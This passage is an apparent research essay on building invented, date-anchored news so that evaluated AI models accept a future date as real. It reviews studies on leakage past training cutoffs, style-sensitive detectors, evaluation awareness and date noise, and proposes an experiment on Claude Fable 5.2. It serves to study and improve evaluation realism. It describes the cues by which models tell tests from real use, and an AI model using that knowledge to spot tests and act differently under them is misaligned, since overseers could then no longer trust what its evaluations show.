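Researchers can compare invented news with real news only for dates that have passed, and the writer may already know what happened then. In an early experiment, *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) asked ChatGPT about events of 2022, including Oscar winners and inflation. The model's training data officially ended in September 2021. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction, while others asked for a story set in the future in which characters described what had happened to them.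 Across 100 prompts, the stories made GPT-4's predictions significantly more accurate.

Like a news article, a story forces the model to settle on an outcome. That may have helped GPT-4 reason about what was likely. It may also have drawn out facts the model had learned from text written after its official cutoff, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave three open models the latest American interest rate, growth and inflation figures for a past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. The prompt told the model to use no other knowledge of the previous three years or anything later. One version gave the true date, such as 15 May 2005, and another set the same figures in early 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have had the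 same information both times, so its forecasts should have matched.

The researchers did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models gave different forecasts under the true and false dates, most noticeably around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic in 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, the models usually recognised the start of a recession under the true date, but put more emphasis on the risk of inflation when the date was given as 2030. One model, Kimi-K2, cited events that it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often showed no sign of such knowledge, but its forecasts still changed with the date.

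Some of the difference could come from the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts set at various dates up to 2035, all too late for the models' training data to cover. Those forecasts usually differed much less, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. They also found few direct references to events after the forecast date. Most of the visible leakage concerned the three years before that date.

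An author therefore can't test anchoring by telling a current model to pretend it is June 2024 and write the news for that autumn. Eliseev and Seleznev consider it safe to score a model's forecasts only for periods after its release, because cutoff dates are too vague. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so in early December only a few weeks of real news would meet that standard.

*Time-R1* relied on cutoff dates. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in August and September 2024, the first two months after its stated cutoff. Leakage could explain that, but so could the continued relevance of the latest news in its training data. Three other models also had their best month in September, so that month's real news may have been easier to match.

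### When a detector reacts to style

An evaluator could also train a detector to tell real news from invented news and see which invented articles it classifies as real. But the detector may learn to recognise machine writing and make little use of the events described.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Chronologic* when they asked models to write as people did between 1831 and 1930. They trained one classifier to estimate when a text was written and another to judge whether a human wrote it. They converted the results to scores from 0 to 100, where 100 means the classifier cannot distinguish a model's answers from genuine writing from the period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 for date but only 23.7 for human authorship.

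The differences between real period writing and a model's imitation can be slight. In explaining why blood flows, an 1888 medical textbook used the phrase "real cause", while a modern model used "primary driver", which was rare before 1960. Models also tended to exaggerate, for example by filling Victorian dialogue with "thee" and "thou". An author of future news might make a similar mistake by mentioning the year, or the latest technology, in every article.

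If a detector reacts mainly to machine style, it will reject anchored and unanchored articles about equally often, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that anchors make no difference. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving their human-authorship score much weight, because fine-tuning can easily raise it. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's human-authorship score from 11.9 to 88.4, while its score for knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.9 to 62.7.

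The tested model might not accept invented news as real even if it wrote the news itself. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weaker answers beside genuine ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time.

Style also affects whether models think they are looking at a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. All the transcripts in this experiment came from ordinary use, but which model had produced them accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judgments, mainly because of writing style. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least like a test. The same model should therefore write all the invented articles in a comparison, and should also rewrite the real ones, as Llama did for Amalvy and Huang.

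Detectors can also use sensational content as a cue. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) tested models on 9,244 political claims that PolitiFact had fact-checked between 2015 and 2024. Even without a web search, the models were better at spotting false claims from recent years, including claims made after their cutoffs. A much smaller model with far less world knowledge showed the same trend. The researchers found that recent false claims were more sensational, so the models were probably recognising a type of claim rather than checking facts.

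The same models did much worse when the false news was sober. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o add believable errors to about 400 NBC News stories from March 2024, then asked five models to rate the plausibility of the real and altered versions without searching the web. The chance that a model rated a random real story above a random altered one was between 54% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. With Google search results, the chance rose to between 78% and 93%.

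A model that can't search has little information for checking a sober report dated after its cutoff. This is encouraging for anyone inventing news, but it also means plausibility ratings may not be sensitive enough to show whether anchors help.

### How much an ordinary change of date matters

A model's answers can change between two dates even when neither date has any significance for the model. An evaluator has to know the size of this effect, called the noise floor, before attributing a change in behaviour to invented news.

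Zahran and colleagues measured it with nine ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026, six models and four benchmarks. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. The models ranged from 2.7% for Mistral-Small-24B to 15.9% for SmolLM3-3B. Most switches cancelled out, so the median change in the overall score was only 2.3 points.

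That is about what chance would produce. If a share *c* of *n* questions switches, and each switch is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the change in the score is

√(*c*/*n*).

Each test had 96 questions, which gives a standard deviation of 2.6 points and an average change of about 2.1 points. At that size, a difference between 2026 and 2027 would have to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from noise. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 1.6 points would be enough.

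Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with dates throughout 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. These are extremes from a whole year, so two random dates would usually differ by much less. No date was consistently good or bad. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. An evaluator should therefore average over several days around each target date, because any single day may raise or lower a particular model's scores.

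When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, the model still received a hidden date, like the one that contradicted Andon Labs' simulation. An evaluator can't run a clean test of invented dates on a model that receives a hidden date.

### A proposed comparison

This newly proposed experiment compares four sets of articles, including real news from the target date, so the model under test must still be available after that date. Claude Fable 5.2 will still be in service in May 2027, so it would suit a target of April 2027, provided that no hidden date reaches it.

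An author would write the invented articles in December 2026 and leave them unchanged, so April's outcomes can't leak into them. In May 2027, the evaluator would collect real articles from April and test the model on all four sets, with web search off and the date in the system prompt matching the articles.

| Set | Date on the articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Real | April 2027 | Real news, rewritten by the model that wrote the other sets |
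| Anchored | April 2027 | Invented news built on scheduled events, forecasts and extrapolated figures |
| Unanchored | April 2027 | Invented news on the same subjects that could belong to any month |
| Present-dated | December 2026 | The unanchored articles with only their dates changed |

The anchored and unanchored articles should match in length, tone and the number of names and figures. Here is a possible pair of headlines for Friday 16 April 2027:

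> French Candidates Hold Final Rallies Before Sunday's Vote
>
> French Unions Hold New Rallies Over Hospital Pay

The model can work out roughly when the French election is due, so it can check the first headline. The second would be just as believable in December, so the author can reuse the article in the present-dated set. The anchors should mostly be events that were publicly known before the model's cutoff.

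Three of the six possible pairs differ in only one respect.

| Pair | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored and present-dated | The date | The effect of the later date alone |
| Anchored and unanchored | The anchors | The effect of anchoring |
| Real and anchored | Whether the events happened | The remaining cost of invention |
| Real and unanchored | Anchors and truth | The whole gap that anchoring might close |
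| Anchored and present-dated | Date and anchors | A combined effect |
| Real and present-dated | Date, anchors and truth | A combined effect |

Before showing the articles to Claude, the evaluator should remove the dates and ask another model with a similar cutoff to guess the month of each one. If its guesses are no better for the anchored articles than for the unanchored ones, the anchors are too weak to justify running the experiment.

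The main measure would be how often Claude accepts the news as real and current. The evaluator could include the articles in an ordinary task, such as preparing a summary for a client, and look for doubts in Claude's reasoning. Since a model may not write down its doubts, the evaluator should also ask afterwards what the date is and whether the articles are genuine. Li and colleagues found that the questions that best reveal evaluation awareness differ between models, so it would be sensible to use a fifth of the articles to choose the wording of these questions and the rest to measure the results.

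The share of the gap that anchoring closes is

(anchored − unanchored) / (real − unanchored),

where each term is the percentage of sets that the model accepts. If it accepts 90% of real sets, 70% of anchored sets and 60% of unanchored sets, anchoring closes a third of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between 60% and 70%, the evaluator would need about 350 separately written sets of each kind. Running the same ten sets 35 times would not do, because the result might depend on a few unusually good or bad articles. Sets that share an anchor are not fully independent either, so the author should use many different events.

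The model might accept anchored news more often than real news, which could happen if the real April contains a shock as strange to the model as the news that Gemini mistook for satire. The formula would then give a figure above 100%, or a negative one if the model accepts real news least of all, so the evaluator should report the three percentages separately. If the model accepts nearly everything, anchors are unnecessary for that model and date, and the evaluator could repeat the experiment with a more distant date.

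To test behaviour as well, the evaluator would give the model the same tasks after each set. The unanchored and present-dated articles have identical text, so a difference larger than the noise floor would come from the date. But no difference would prove little if the model never accepted the later date. Anchored news might be more convincing, but its subjects, such as an election, could also affect behaviour. An evaluator who wants to use anchored news for behavioural tests should therefore add a fifth set, of anchored articles for December 2026, and compare it with the anchored articles for April.
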